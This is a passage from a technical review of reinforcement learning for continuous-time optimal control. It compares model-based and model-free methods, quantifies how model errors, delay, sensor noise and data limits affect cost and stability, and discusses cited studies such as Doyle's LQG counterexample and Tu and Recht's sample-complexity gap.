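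Every iteration then uses the same integrals of products of the state variables, computed from the recording. By the theorem, the learned control laws match Kleinman's sequence to first order near the target, so the guarantees of stability and optimality are local.

The baselines for the hypersonic vehicle were two versions of fitted value iteration, a deep-learning method that trains a network to represent the optimal cost. The robust version also trains against an adversary that disturbs the plant. The figures are average costs over a range of starting states.

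| Lift error | Integral performance approximation | Continuous fitted value iteration | Robust fitted value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.7 | 29.8 | 33.4 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 36.4 | 41.5 |
| 25% | 32.5 | 63.8 | 74.2 |

At the largest error, the cost of Wallace and Si's method, integral performance approximation, had risen by 31 per cent, and the costs of the other two had more than doubled. This difference reflects access to data more than the quality of the algorithms. Fitted value iteration needs millions of training runs, so it had to train on the nominal model, whereas integral performance approximation learned from the altered vehicle itself. An engineer with a real vehicle would face the same constraint, but the table does not show how fitted value iteration would perform with an accurate simulator of the altered vehicle.

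The zero-error row is a fairer test of the algorithms, and it shows a smaller gap. On a strict criterion, which required the flight-path angle to be within 0.01 degrees of its target after 25 seconds, the new method succeeded in every trial at all three error levels. Continuous fitted value iteration succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with an accurate model. On a looser criterion of 0.1 degrees after 50 seconds, all three methods succeeded in at least 99 per cent of trials. On a simulated pendulum, continuous fitted value iteration had the lower average cost with an accurate model and with a 10 per cent error, but the higher average cost with a 25 per cent error.

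In their conference slides, Wallace and Si report needing 30 samples from one run of the hypersonic vehicle, compared with 173 million samples from 5.25 million runs. Training took 2.75 seconds instead of about 4,600. The sample counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because each of the 30 samples covers a whole interval, and computing its integrals takes many sensor readings. The number of runs matters more to anyone who has to fly the vehicle. These tests, like those of 2023, were simulations.

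### An identified drift that stays out of the critic's equation

An estimate of the drift can also help a controller whose critic never evaluates the drift. In *Predefined-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Inverse-Optimal Design*, Vu (2026) aims to bring the state close to the target by a deadline the designer sets, from any starting state in the region of interest. The designer picks an energy-like function $V_d$ and requires it to fall at a rate that combines a low power of $V_d$ with a high one.

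Under $dV/dt = -V^2$, $V$ falls to 1 within one second, however large its starting value. Under $dV/dt = -\sqrt V$, it then falls from 1 to exactly zero in two seconds, whereas exponential decay never reaches zero. Using both powers therefore bounds the total time, and rescaling the rates sets that bound to the chosen deadline.

Vu next uses inverse-optimal control to derive a cost function for which this behaviour is optimal. The cost has the form $L_1(x)u + L_2(x) + u^\top Ru$. The formulas for $L_1$ and $L_2$ contain the drift because the control effort needed depends on what the plant would do by itself. The identified drift appears nowhere else. The identifier fits the drift from changes in the state over intervals, which avoids measuring derivatives. The critic then learns from integral Bellman equations on recorded data, and an eigenvalue test like the one above checks whether the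 stored data are sufficient.

This separation keeps identification errors out of the critic's equation. But the errors still change the cost function that the critic is meant to minimise, and they enlarge the region around the target that the state is guaranteed to reach by the deadline.

It is also unclear how much the critic adds, since it is useful only to the extent that the identified drift is wrong. If the identified drift were exact, the optimal cost would be $V_d$, which the designer already has, and Vu's formula would give the control law without learning.

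The theorem also requires that the input be able to change $V_d$ at every state except the target, which severely restricts the method. For the pendulum with $V_d = \tfrac12(\theta^2+\omega^2)$, torque has no immediate effect on $V_d$ when the angular velocity is zero, so the condition fails at every turning point of a swing. Choosing another $V_d$ changes the states where the condition fails but cannot eliminate them. With a constant $g$, the condition can hold only if the plant has as many independent inputs as state variables, which excludes most vehicles and robots. Vu tested the method only in simulation.

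### Training the actor on imagined data

Bellman-error extrapolation uses the model to predict what would happen over the next instant. A controller can also simulate many steps with an estimated model and train on the resulting trajectories as if they were real.

In *Reinforcement Twinning*, Schena, Marques and colleagues (2023) estimate the dynamics during control with a digital twin, a physical model whose uncertain parts adapt to data from the plant. They train two controllers side by side. One improves by differentiating the cost through the twin, and the other uses model-free reinforcement learning. The better controller runs the real system, and if the other stops improving, it receives a copy of the better one. Neither controller depends entirely on the twin being right. They tested the scheme in simplified simulations of a wind turbine, a flapping-wing drone and a cryogenic fuel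 tank.

The general idea goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of around 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent uses the observed transition to update both its value estimates and its model. It then makes several more value updates from transitions that the model generates, usually starting from states the agent has visited before. These extra updates let the agent learn more from each real step, which is useful when real steps are harder to obtain than computation. Kamalapurkar and colleagues' method has much the same structure in continuous time, except that its simulated experience consists of rates of change instead of complete steps.

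World-model agents replace Dyna's simple model with a large neural network, so the approach works with camera images. The network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how this list changes under the agent's actions and what reward follows. In *Dream to Control* (2020), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues trained an actor and a critic on simulated tasks, using only such predictions. From each recorded state, the network predicted 15 steps ahead, and the critic estimated the value of everything after that. The actor improved by backpropagation through the predicted steps, much as in Werbos's adaptive critic of the 1970s.

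The same approach has worked on hardware. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues trained a four-legged robot without a simulator. Starting on its back, the robot learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour. More recent agents can train without live interaction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent from recorded play of the video game Minecraft. The agent learned to obtain diamonds, which takes many thousands of steps, by practising only inside its world model.

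Training an actor for longer inside a model also gives it more opportunity to exploit the model's errors. A fitted model is usually most accurate near its data, and minimizing predicted cost does not keep the actor in that region.

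## What an error in the model does to cost and stability

A world model can be wrong in thousands of ways, but the scalar plant's drift has only one parameter, $a$. A short calculation therefore gives the full effect of an error in $a$.

### The scalar plant with the wrong drift

The real plant is still $dx/dt = x + u$, whose optimal gain and optimal cost are both 2.414. Suppose a drift-evaluating learner uses the formula $dx/dt = \hat a x + u$ instead. Under gain $k$, with critic weight $w$, it computes the Bellman error

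$$\hat e = \big[\,1 + k^2 - 2w(k-\hat a)\,\big]x^2.$$

The real plant supplies only the state $x$, so the weight settles where the bracket is zero, at the cost of gain $k$ on the assumed plant. Repeated improvement then leads to the assumed plant's optimal gain, and the true cost of that gain follows from Kleinman's formula with $a = 1$:

$$\hat k = \hat a + \sqrt{\hat a^2+1}, \qquad \text{true cost} = \frac{1+\hat k^2}{2(\hat k-1)}.$$

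| Assumed $\hat a$ | Learned gain, which is also the critic's estimate of the cost | True cost | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.236 | 2.927 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 3.303 | 2.586 | 7.1% |
| 1.1 | 2.587 | 2.424 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.414 | 2.414 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.245 | 2.426 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.618 | 2.927 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 10.58 | 338% |
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | Unstable |
| −0.5 | 0.618 | Infinite | Unstable |

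A 10 per cent error in the drift raises the true cost very little. With an assumed $a$ of 0.5, the true cost is 21 per cent above the optimum, and the critic estimates it as 1.618 instead of 2.927. The system stops being stable when the assumed $a$ falls to 0, where the state neither grows nor decays. At −0.5, the state doubles about every 1.8 seconds.

Underestimating the drift by 0.5 raises the cost as much as overestimating it by 1, because an overestimate leads to a high gain, which wastes control effort but keeps this plant stable.

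An error in the model can destabilize the real plant even when the initial gain is safe. With $\hat a = -0.5$ and an initial gain of 2, the first improvement lowers the gain to 1, at which the real plant no longer settles, and the second lowers it to 0.667, at which the plant diverges. The Bellman error the learner computes is still zero at the end of every evaluation.

The recorded motion contains evidence of the model error. Under gain 1.618, starting from $x = 1$, the real plant accumulates a cost of 0.340 in the first 0.1 seconds, while the critic's estimate falls by only 0.188. This mismatch is the integral Bellman error. A drift-evaluating learner never computes it, but an engineer could monitor it with little extra computation.

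The same recording can also be used for re-identification, which means fitting the model again. The state falls from 1 to 0.940, a decay rate of 0.618 per second, and subtracting this rate from the gain of 1.618 gives $a = 1$. An identifier refits the model continuously, but it can correct only errors that its formula can represent.

### Small and large errors in the linear-quadratic problem

For any stabilising gain $k$ on the scalar plant, the excess cost is exactly

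$$\frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2(k-1)}, \qquad k^* = 1+\sqrt2.$$

The numerator is proportional to the square of the gain error because cost is flat near its minimum. For small errors, the gain error is proportional to the model error, so a small model error adds little to the cost. The denominator shrinks to zero as the gain approaches the edge of stability, so the excess cost grows without bound there. For a model error of 0.5, the small-error approximation predicts an excess of 11 per cent. The actual excess is 7 per cent if the error moves the gain away from the edge of stability and 21 per cent if it moves the gain towards it.

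Designing a controller as if an estimated model were exact is called certainty equivalence. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved that the square law also holds with many state variables. For the discrete-time regulator with random disturbances, if the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are each within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. Estimation errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples, so the extra cost shrinks as $1/N$.

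Their first theorem applies only when the model error is very small, because its constant contains the ninth power of a number that exceeds the norms of the plant, gain and cost matrices by at least 1. Even if the largest of those norms is only 1, the theorem covers model errors below about 0.003 at best. An engineer can therefore rely on the theorem for the rate of improvement, but can hardly use it to set a model-error tolerance for a particular machine.

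For continuous time, *Reinforcement Learning Policies in Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2021) derives a bound on how wrong $A$ and $B$ may be before the computed gain fails to stabilise the plant. The guaranteed margin is smaller when the closed-loop state variables are strongly coupled. It is also smaller when the gain is large, because feedback multiplies any error in $B$ by the gain.

Robust design gives up some performance to tolerate larger model errors. The designer chooses a controller that works for every plant within the error bound, not just the estimated one. Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with a robust method by Sarah Dean and colleagues. The robust method's extra cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, but its guarantee covers considerably larger errors. Dean's experiments showed the same pattern. Certainty equivalence is therefore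 the better choice when the model is accurate, and robust design when it is still rough.

### Errors at each step of policy iteration

These results assume that the designer solves the control problem exactly for the inaccurate model. An actor-critic also makes a new error each time it evaluates a policy, and these errors could in principle accumulate.

For the linear-quadratic problem they do not, provided they are small. Pang, Bian and Jiang (2020), in *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation*, treat Kleinman's iteration as a dynamical system whose state is the cost matrix and whose disturbance is the evaluation error $\Delta G_i$. Near the optimum,

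$$\|\tilde P_i - P^*\| \;\le\; \sigma^i\,\|\tilde P_0-P^*\| + \frac{c}{1-\sigma}\,\sup_j\|\Delta G_j\|, \qquad 0<\sigma<1.$$

The first term is the effect of the starting point, and it decays to zero. The second is a permanent offset proportional to the largest error. This property is called local input-to-state stability. If the errors shrink to zero, the iteration converges to the true optimum. With a positive definite state cost, Pang and colleagues extend the result to any stabilising initial gain, although the permitted error then depends on that gain.

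If every evaluation on the scalar plant were 0.1 too low, the gain would settle at 2.318 instead of 2.414, and the true cost would rise by only 0.15 per cent. A wrong drift is also a persistent error, which further iterations neither amplify nor remove.

Pang and colleagues also prove that off-policy policy iteration tolerates small unknown disturbances in its data. They tested it on a model of a stirred-tank reactor, using 140 intervals of 0.1 seconds, with two sizes of disturbance and two starting gains. Every learned gain stabilised the reactor, and the final error grew with the disturbance. However, the reactor is stable without control, with eigenvalues of −1 and −12. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much error an unstable plant would tolerate.

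*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar local result for policy iteration in discrete time. *Convergence and Robustness of Value and Policy Iteration* (2024) also covers value iteration, with errors in $A$ and $B$ that can change from one step to the next.

### Stability margins, and Doyle's counterexample

A stability margin measures how far the real plant can differ from the model before the controller fails to stabilize it. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the input's effect can be multiplied. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the feedback loop can tolerate at the frequency where its overall gain is 1.

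In continuous time, the exact linear quadratic regulator with full state measurement keeps the loop stable if the input has at least half its modelled effect, or if the loop has up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag. On the scalar plant, the optimal controller keeps the loop stable if the input has more than 0.414 times its modelled effect, or if the loop has up to 65 degrees of extra lag.

Tsitsiklis and Athans, in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable Nonlinear Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, extended these margins to nonlinear plants in which the control enters linearly and has a quadratic cost. Most of the continuous-time methods described so far assume such plants. However, the guarantee applies to the exactly optimal control law and does not necessarily hold for an actor with an approximate critic.

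*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, gives a discrete-time example in which a small model error makes the controlled system unstable. The plant has two registers. At each step the first takes the old value of the second, and the second takes the value of the command. Without control, both are zero after two steps. If the objective is to keep the registers equal, with no penalty on control effort, the best command copies the second register. But if the real input is 1 per cent stronger than in the model, the stored value grows by 1 per cent at every step, without limit. The continuous-time guarantee requires a positive penalty on control effort, which this problem lacks.

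The guarantee also disappears when the controller has to estimate part of the state. The standard solution, linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, applies the regulator's gain to an estimate from a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a running copy of the model. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins at all. His plant has two unstable state variables and a sensor for only the first:

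$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1+x_2+w, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2+mu+w, \qquad y = x_1+v.$$

Here $w$ and $v$ are noise, and $m$ is the true strength of the input, which the controller takes to be 1. Let $q$ be the weight on the state in the cost and $s$ the assumed intensity of $w$. The optimal design is stable only if

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1+\frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d = 2+\sqrt{4+s}.$$

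As $q$ and $s$ grow, both limits approach 1. With both at 1,000, a 0.09 per cent increase in the strength of the input destabilises the plant. Even with smaller $q$ and $s$, the upper limit never exceeds 1.0625, because $f$ and $d$ are never below 4. The instability arises because the filter predicts the effect of each command with $m = 1$, so it estimates the state wrongly whenever the real value of $m$ differs.

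Learning without a model leads to the same fragility. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) applied policy search to a discrete-time version of Doyle's problem. The search adjusted four controller parameters to improve the reward, starting from 30,000 random points, and found a controller whose cost was about 8 per cent above the optimum.

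| Controller | Permitted input strength | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG, from the model | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Policy search | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

An input just over 1 per cent stronger than in training would destabilise the learned controller. More data would not help, since Venkataraman and Seiler had already trained it with exact rewards and gradients instead of noisy simulated averages. The objective contains no term for robustness, so a better optimiser would only get closer to the fragile optimum. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that a controller trained on one robot could fail on another of the same type because of manufacturing tolerances.

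One remedy is to perturb the plant's input at random during training, so that a controller with small stability margins already performs badly in training. Larger perturbations trade more performance for robustness. This method improved the margins on Doyle's plant and on a simplified flexible structure.

An engineer can also measure margins on the plant itself. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes experiments that estimate gain and delay margins without a model, and treats robustness as an objective alongside performance.

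Model-free methods can also solve formal robust-control problems. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) gives a policy-gradient method that provably does so with a finite number of samples. The difficulty is keeping every intermediate controller robust, because a disturbance could destabilise the plant if robustness is lost during learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) proves that a two-loop version of policy iteration for such problems tolerates small errors in its steps.

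### Missing dynamics, delay and actuator limits

A wrong value of $a$ can be corrected without changing the model's form. Other errors arise because the model leaves something out, and changing $a$ cannot correct them.

If only $a$ is uncertain, a cautious designer can assume a large value and accept the wasted effort. An unmodelled delay makes that strategy dangerous. At the optimal gain, the scalar plant stays stable with a delay of up to about 0.52 seconds. If the actual delay is 0.2 seconds, the gain must stay below about 7.2. Assuming $a = 4$ gives a gain of 8.1, so the closed loop is unstable.

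A control loop with a large phase margin may still tolerate little delay. Reducing the weight on control effort to a hundredth of its value raises the scalar plant's phase margin from 65 to 85 degrees but cuts the tolerable delay from 0.52 to 0.13 seconds, because the same delay causes much more phase lag in the faster loop.

Actuator limits cause another kind of failure. If the command must stay between $-1$ and $1$, no control law can bring the scalar plant back from $x = 1.1$, because the drift is stronger than the actuator. A critic trained without the limit will still assign that state a finite cost.

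Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of a missing lag on a simulated motor. They scaled time so that the motor's main time constant was 1, and added a smaller time constant $\tau$ that neither learner included in its state. One learner fitted a quadratic critic over states and actions, without a model. The other fitted a linear model and solved the Riccati equation. For each learner, they reduced the penalty on control effort until the loop reached fixed limits on its stability margins, then recorded the rise time, which is the time the output takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value.

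| Neglected time constant $\tau$ | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

Without the lag, the two learners perform identically. With a lag of a hundredth of the main time constant, the model-free controller has to be more than thirteen times slower to keep the same margins, while the model-based one slows by about 40 per cent. One likely reason is that action-dependent critics are weak at short time steps, so a small unexplained effect of earlier commands badly distorts the part of the score that sets the gain. Filtering the states and commands reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it.

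The result comes from one plant and one simple kind of model-free learner, so it does not rank the two approaches in general. But it contradicts the idea that a learner avoids modelling errors by having no model. Using two state variables as the critic's input assumes that those two are enough to predict the future cost, which is an assumption about the dynamics.

Svedlund and colleagues recommend fitting a few physical parameters and using feedback to correct the remaining errors. Their model of a simulated electric truck left out the motor's lag and simplified the effect of slopes, yet the fitted parameters came within 0.5 per cent of their true values. A feedback controller with integral action, which keeps adjusting until a steady error disappears, corrects for load disturbances and the remaining model error. The controller also accounts for actuator limits, so the integral does not keep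 growing while the motor is at full power.

### A model-free policy from a poor simulator

Vernade and colleagues' frozen running policy failed when they changed the simulator's damping. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) tested a similar mismatch on a physical cart that has to balance a pendulum on a short track.

They trained the same small network in two simulators using REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that has no critic and uses no formula for the dynamics in its update. The detailed simulator followed the physics of the laboratory apparatus. The simplified one was linear and left out friction on the cart and at the hinge, as well as some rotational energy. Training succeeded in both, and the policy trained in the simplified simulator also kept the system balanced in the detailed simulator.

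On the real cart, the policy trained in the simplified simulator failed in three of five runs. The pendulum fell or the cart left the track after about 5, 4 and 30 seconds. In the other two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. Without further tuning, the policy trained in the detailed simulator balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

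Xu and Tran trace the failure mainly to the missing friction on the cart. They simulated both policies on the detailed model and ranked its twelve parameters by their influence on the motion. Cart friction ranked fifth under the policy that had trained without it and ninth under the other. The other two omitted parameters mattered little under either policy. The published parameter values make the explanation plausible, since the neglected friction accounts for about 41 per cent of the total damping on the cart. (The rest comes from the motor's electrical resistance to motion, which the simplified model kept.)

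The evidence is still indirect, because Xu and Tran did not retrain the policy with only the cart friction restored. The policy that failed in the laboratory also balanced the detailed simulation, which included friction, so friction alone cannot explain the failures. More probably the policy was only just robust enough for the simulation, and noise or some other difference in the laboratory made it fail. A further simulation supports this explanation. The policy from the simplified model stabilised the detailed model from 20 per cent of about 81,000 sampled starting states, while the policy from the detailed model did so from 57 per cent.

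A better simulator is one remedy. Another is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters between training episodes so that the policy has to work across a range of plants.

Suppose the designer of a controller for the scalar plant estimates $a$ at 0.5, but thinks the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The designer could use randomised training, drawing 0 or 1 with equal probability and minimising the average cost, or robust design, which minimises the worst cost in the range.

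| Design | Gain | Excess cost if $a=0$ | If $a=0.5$ | If $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence at 0.5 | 1.618 | 12% | 0 | 21% |
| Randomised training on 0 and 1 | 2.06 | 27% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Worst case from 0 to 1 | 2.414 | 41% | 10% | 0 |

Randomisation removes most of the loss on the real plant, where $a = 1$, but adds a modest cost if the original estimate was right. The benefit depends on the range of $a$ used in training. Randomising between −1 and 0 gives a gain of 0.84, which still does not stabilise the real plant. Randomisation also cannot prepare a policy for a delay or friction term that is missing from all the training simulators.

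A fixed policy has to compromise among all the plants in the range. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, can infer from recent motion which plant it is controlling. Xu and Tran note that researchers have successfully transferred such policies to hardware, even from a crude simulator.

### Compounding errors and exploitation

Simulators and world models usually predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the starting point for the next, so the errors can compound. Suppose each prediction adds an error of $\varepsilon$, and an error in the state grows by a factor $L$ per step. After $H$ steps the total error is

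$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

For the scalar plant with steps of 0.1 seconds and a fixed sequence of commands, $L$ is 1.105 and the error after 15 steps is $33\varepsilon$. If the simulated controller applies feedback with gain 2, $L$ is 0.905 and the error is $8.2\varepsilon$. Short predictions are therefore safer, especially for unstable plants. Hafner and colleagues' agent, for example, can predict a few steps and use its critic to estimate the value of the rest. But if the critic learned from the same model, its estimate also contains the model's errors.

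Optimisation makes model errors more harmful because it favours plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose a planner compares 50 equally good plans, and the model's errors in their costs are independent and normally distributed. On average, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will look 2.2 standard deviations better than it is, or 3.2 if the planner compares 1,000 plans. A more thorough search therefore tends to underestimate the cost of its chosen plan by more. An actor that follows the model's gradient has much the same problem, because it gradually moves towards states where the predicted cost is too low.

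The scalar learner with $\hat a = -0.5$ is a simple case of such exploitation. Its model predicts that the state will decay without control, so the optimiser uses less control effort, but the real state does not decay on its own.

### When better predictions did not improve planning

Model errors do not always matter this much. In one setting studied in *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), models with better predictions often did not produce better control. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a noisy distance sensor. Wang trained four kinds of model on the same 200 episodes. The same planner then used each model to compare 50 candidate plans over ten steps. Prediction error is the mean squared error over those ten steps.

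| Model | Prediction error | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a hidden state | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Average of three physics-based models | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Plain neural network | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The plain network's prediction error was twice the recurrent model's, but their rewards were similar. The same was true with other planners and with an actor-critic trained inside the models. In another test, Wang increased the plain network's training data from 25 to 400 episodes. Its prediction error fell by a factor of 3.4, but its reward hardly changed.

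Wang's explanation is that a planner only needs to rank its options. If a hidden obstacle or an unknown damping coefficient shifts the predicted cost of every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Wang tested this on a pendulum whose damping changed between episodes and was hidden from the controller. One model had eight times the prediction error of the other, but their rewards did not differ significantly. The error shared by all plans was 3.1 times the remaining error for the more accurate model and 6.6 times for the less accurate one. If those factors apply to the total prediction error, the part that can change the ranking was still about four times larger for the less accurate model, so shared errors explain only part of the result.

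Wang's statistical test counted two average rewards as equivalent if they were within 1.0 of each other. That is a wide margin when the averages are around −2, and one of the three comparisons only just passed. The choice of model also affected safety, since using the averaged model led to collisions almost three times as often as using the plain network, even though the averaged model predicted better. The study gives stronger evidence that prediction error is a poor way to choose between models than that model errors are harmless.

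Wang limits the finding to partly observed settings with abrupt costs such as collisions, and notes that on smooth, fully observed benchmarks, models that predict better also plan better. The scalar plant is also smooth and fully observed. An error in its drift changes the ranking of gains. Under a model with $\hat a = -0.5$, a gain of 0.618 ranks above 2.414, although 0.618 does not stabilize the plant.

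A common defence against exploitation is to penalise plans with uncertain predicted outcomes, for instance because several copies of the model give different predictions. Wang also tested this, and collisions rose from 26 to 30 and then 34 per cent as the penalty increased. Uncertainty was highest in open space, where data were sparse, and fairly low for moving obstacles already in the training data, so the penalty steered the robot towards places that were predictable but not necessarily safe. With 200 episodes per setting, the rise could partly be chance, but there was no sign that the penalty reduced collisions. A penalty based on the distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1 per cent with the same model and planner.

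## What learning without a model costs in data and excitation

Errors in a model of the drift don't affect a model-free learner, but all its information has to come from data collected on the running plant. Counting equations gives a first estimate of how much more data that takes.

Integrating a linear plant, $dx/dt = Ax + Bu$, over an interval gives

$$x(t+T)-x(t) = A\int_t^{t+T}x\,d\tau + B\int_t^{t+T}u\,d\tau.$$

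With $n$ state variables, each interval supplies $n$ equations for identifying the model. It supplies only one for an integral critic, which matches the change in a single number, the cost. For a machine with 12 state variables and 4 inputs, $A$ and $B$ contain 192 unknowns, which can be found from 16 intervals. Off-policy policy iteration has fewer unknowns, 126, but needs 126 intervals. For the F-16 model, identifying $A$ and $B$ takes 4 intervals and off-policy policy iteration takes 9. These are minimum counts for perfect measurements, and noise raises both.

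### The gap on the linear quadratic regulator

Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the two approaches on a linear, discrete-time plant with a fully measured state and random disturbances at every step.

The first comparison is for policy evaluation, where a fixed stabilising gain $K$ controls the plant and both methods estimate the cost matrix $P$ from the same recording. The model-based method fits the closed-loop matrix $A+BK$ by least squares and then computes $P$ from it. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the critic's weights directly to the observed costs, using a regression similar to the integral critic's.

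As the recording grows, the model-free estimate always has the larger expected squared error. On one family of plants, with $N$ recorded steps, the two errors scale as

$$\text{model-based: } \frac{n^2}{N}, \qquad \text{model-free: } \frac{n^3}{N},$$

with the same dependence on how quickly the closed loop settles. The model-free method therefore needs at least about $n$ times as much data for the same accuracy. Tu and Recht even gave it the true average cost per step, which it would normally have to estimate. They also proved that no estimator can improve on the $n^2/N$ scaling across this family.

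Their second comparison concerns finding a good control law. The model-based method applies random inputs in $N$ separate runs, fits $A$ and $B$, and solves the Riccati equation. The model-free method is REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm that Xu and Tran used on their cart. Its gradient estimates are very noisy, so practitioners subtract a predicted cost, called a baseline, to reduce the noise. In the table, $m$ is the number of inputs and $H$ the number of steps in a run.

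| Method | Excess cost after $N$ runs | Multiple of the model-based figure for $n=12$, $m=4$, $H=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | $nm/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, advantage baseline | $m^2n/N$ | 4 |
| Policy gradient, value-function baseline | $Hmn^2/N$ | 1,200 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | $H^2mn^3/N$ | 1,440,000 |

The first row is an upper bound and the others are lower bounds. All of them omit constants, so the last column shows how the bounds scale, not the ratio to expect on a particular machine. Tu and Recht supplied the exact value and advantage functions, although computing them requires the dynamics. With the advantage baseline, the gap is only a factor of $m$, which disappears for a plant with one input. Most of the gap in the other two rows comes from the variance of the gradient estimate, and a good critic reduces that variance.

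The family of plants behind this table is also narrow. Every plant is stable without control, the objective does not penalize control effort, and one command can cancel the predictable part of the next state. Tu and Recht chose this family because policy gradient is guaranteed to converge on it.

### What the limit leaves open, and later results

An asymptotic result describes the error once the recording is long enough, but not how long that is. An engineer with 90 seconds of flight data cannot tell from the theorem whether that is long enough. The policy-evaluation gap has some support at finite lengths. Tu and Recht cite an earlier finite-sample bound for the temporal-difference method with the same $n^3$ dependence, up to logarithms.

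The comparison also assumes that the plant is linear, so Tu and Recht's fitted model can represent it exactly. Their theorems therefore cannot test the belief, common among practitioners, that model-free methods need more data but do better in the end because an imperfect model biases the controller. The theorems also cover only the two model-free algorithms that Tu and Recht analysed.

Later papers have improved the model-free results. *On the Analysis of Model-Free Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Jin, Schmitt and Wen, 2020) compares policy gradient with an actor-critic on a discounted version of the problem. Its bound on the number of policy updates contains $1/(1-\gamma)^7$ for policy gradient and $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the actor-critic, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these terms differ by a factor of $10^{12}$. The reduction in data is smaller because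 the actor-critic also needs samples to train its critic. These are also upper bounds, and policy gradient may need fewer updates in practice. Still, the result gives a theoretical reason for adding a critic.

*Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) presents a method that reuses old data and needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Mania and colleagues proved the same rate for certainty equivalence. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) removes the need for a stabilising first policy, but the number of samples grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times the data rather than ten times. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic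 Data* (2025) also analyses finite samples rather than limits.

Careful reuse of data can therefore close the gap in how the data requirement grows with accuracy. Tu and Recht's gap is in how the requirement grows with the size of the plant, and a rate in $\epsilon$ does not show whether data reuse closes that gap too.

### Sensor noise and the length of the interval

In Tu and Recht's setting, disturbances affect the plant's state, but the sensors are exact. Sensor errors cause a different problem for integral methods, which divide a measured cost by a measured change in state.

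For the same scalar plant, the gain is 2, the starting state is 1, and the true critic weight is 2.5. Suppose the first state reading and the accumulated cost are exact, but the second state reading is 0.01 too high.

| Interval $T$ | True drop in $x^2$ | Measured drop | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.8647 | 0.8572 | 2.52 |
| 0.1 s | 0.1813 | 0.1631 | 2.78 |
| 0.02 s | 0.0392 | 0.0195 | 5.03 |
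| 0.01 s | 0.0198 | −0.0001 | −497 |

The state falls by just under 0.01 in a hundredth of a second, so the sensor error hides the whole movement. The plant appears to have accumulated cost without getting closer to the target. The improvement step would then set the gain to −497, and the state would double every 1.4 milliseconds.

A reading error $\delta$ shrinks the measured drop by a fraction of approximately $\delta/\sinh T$. For short intervals this is nearly $\delta/T$, so an interval one-tenth as long makes the fractional error about ten times as large.

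Averaging over many intervals does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the 0.01-second experiment from $x=1$ is repeated many times, with independent random errors of standard deviation 0.01 in both readings, and the weight is fitted by ordinary least squares. The errors average out of the mean drop, but the fit divides by the sum of the squared drops, which the squared errors increase. The estimate settles at about 0.83, which would not stabilise the plant as the next gain. With intervals of 0.1 seconds, the same procedure settles at about 2.45.

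If the drift formula is exact, the drift-evaluating critic does not have this weakness on the scalar plant. Its Bellman error is $(5-2w)x^2$, so a measurement error in $x$ changes the size of the Bellman error but not the weight at which it is zero, $w = 5/2$.

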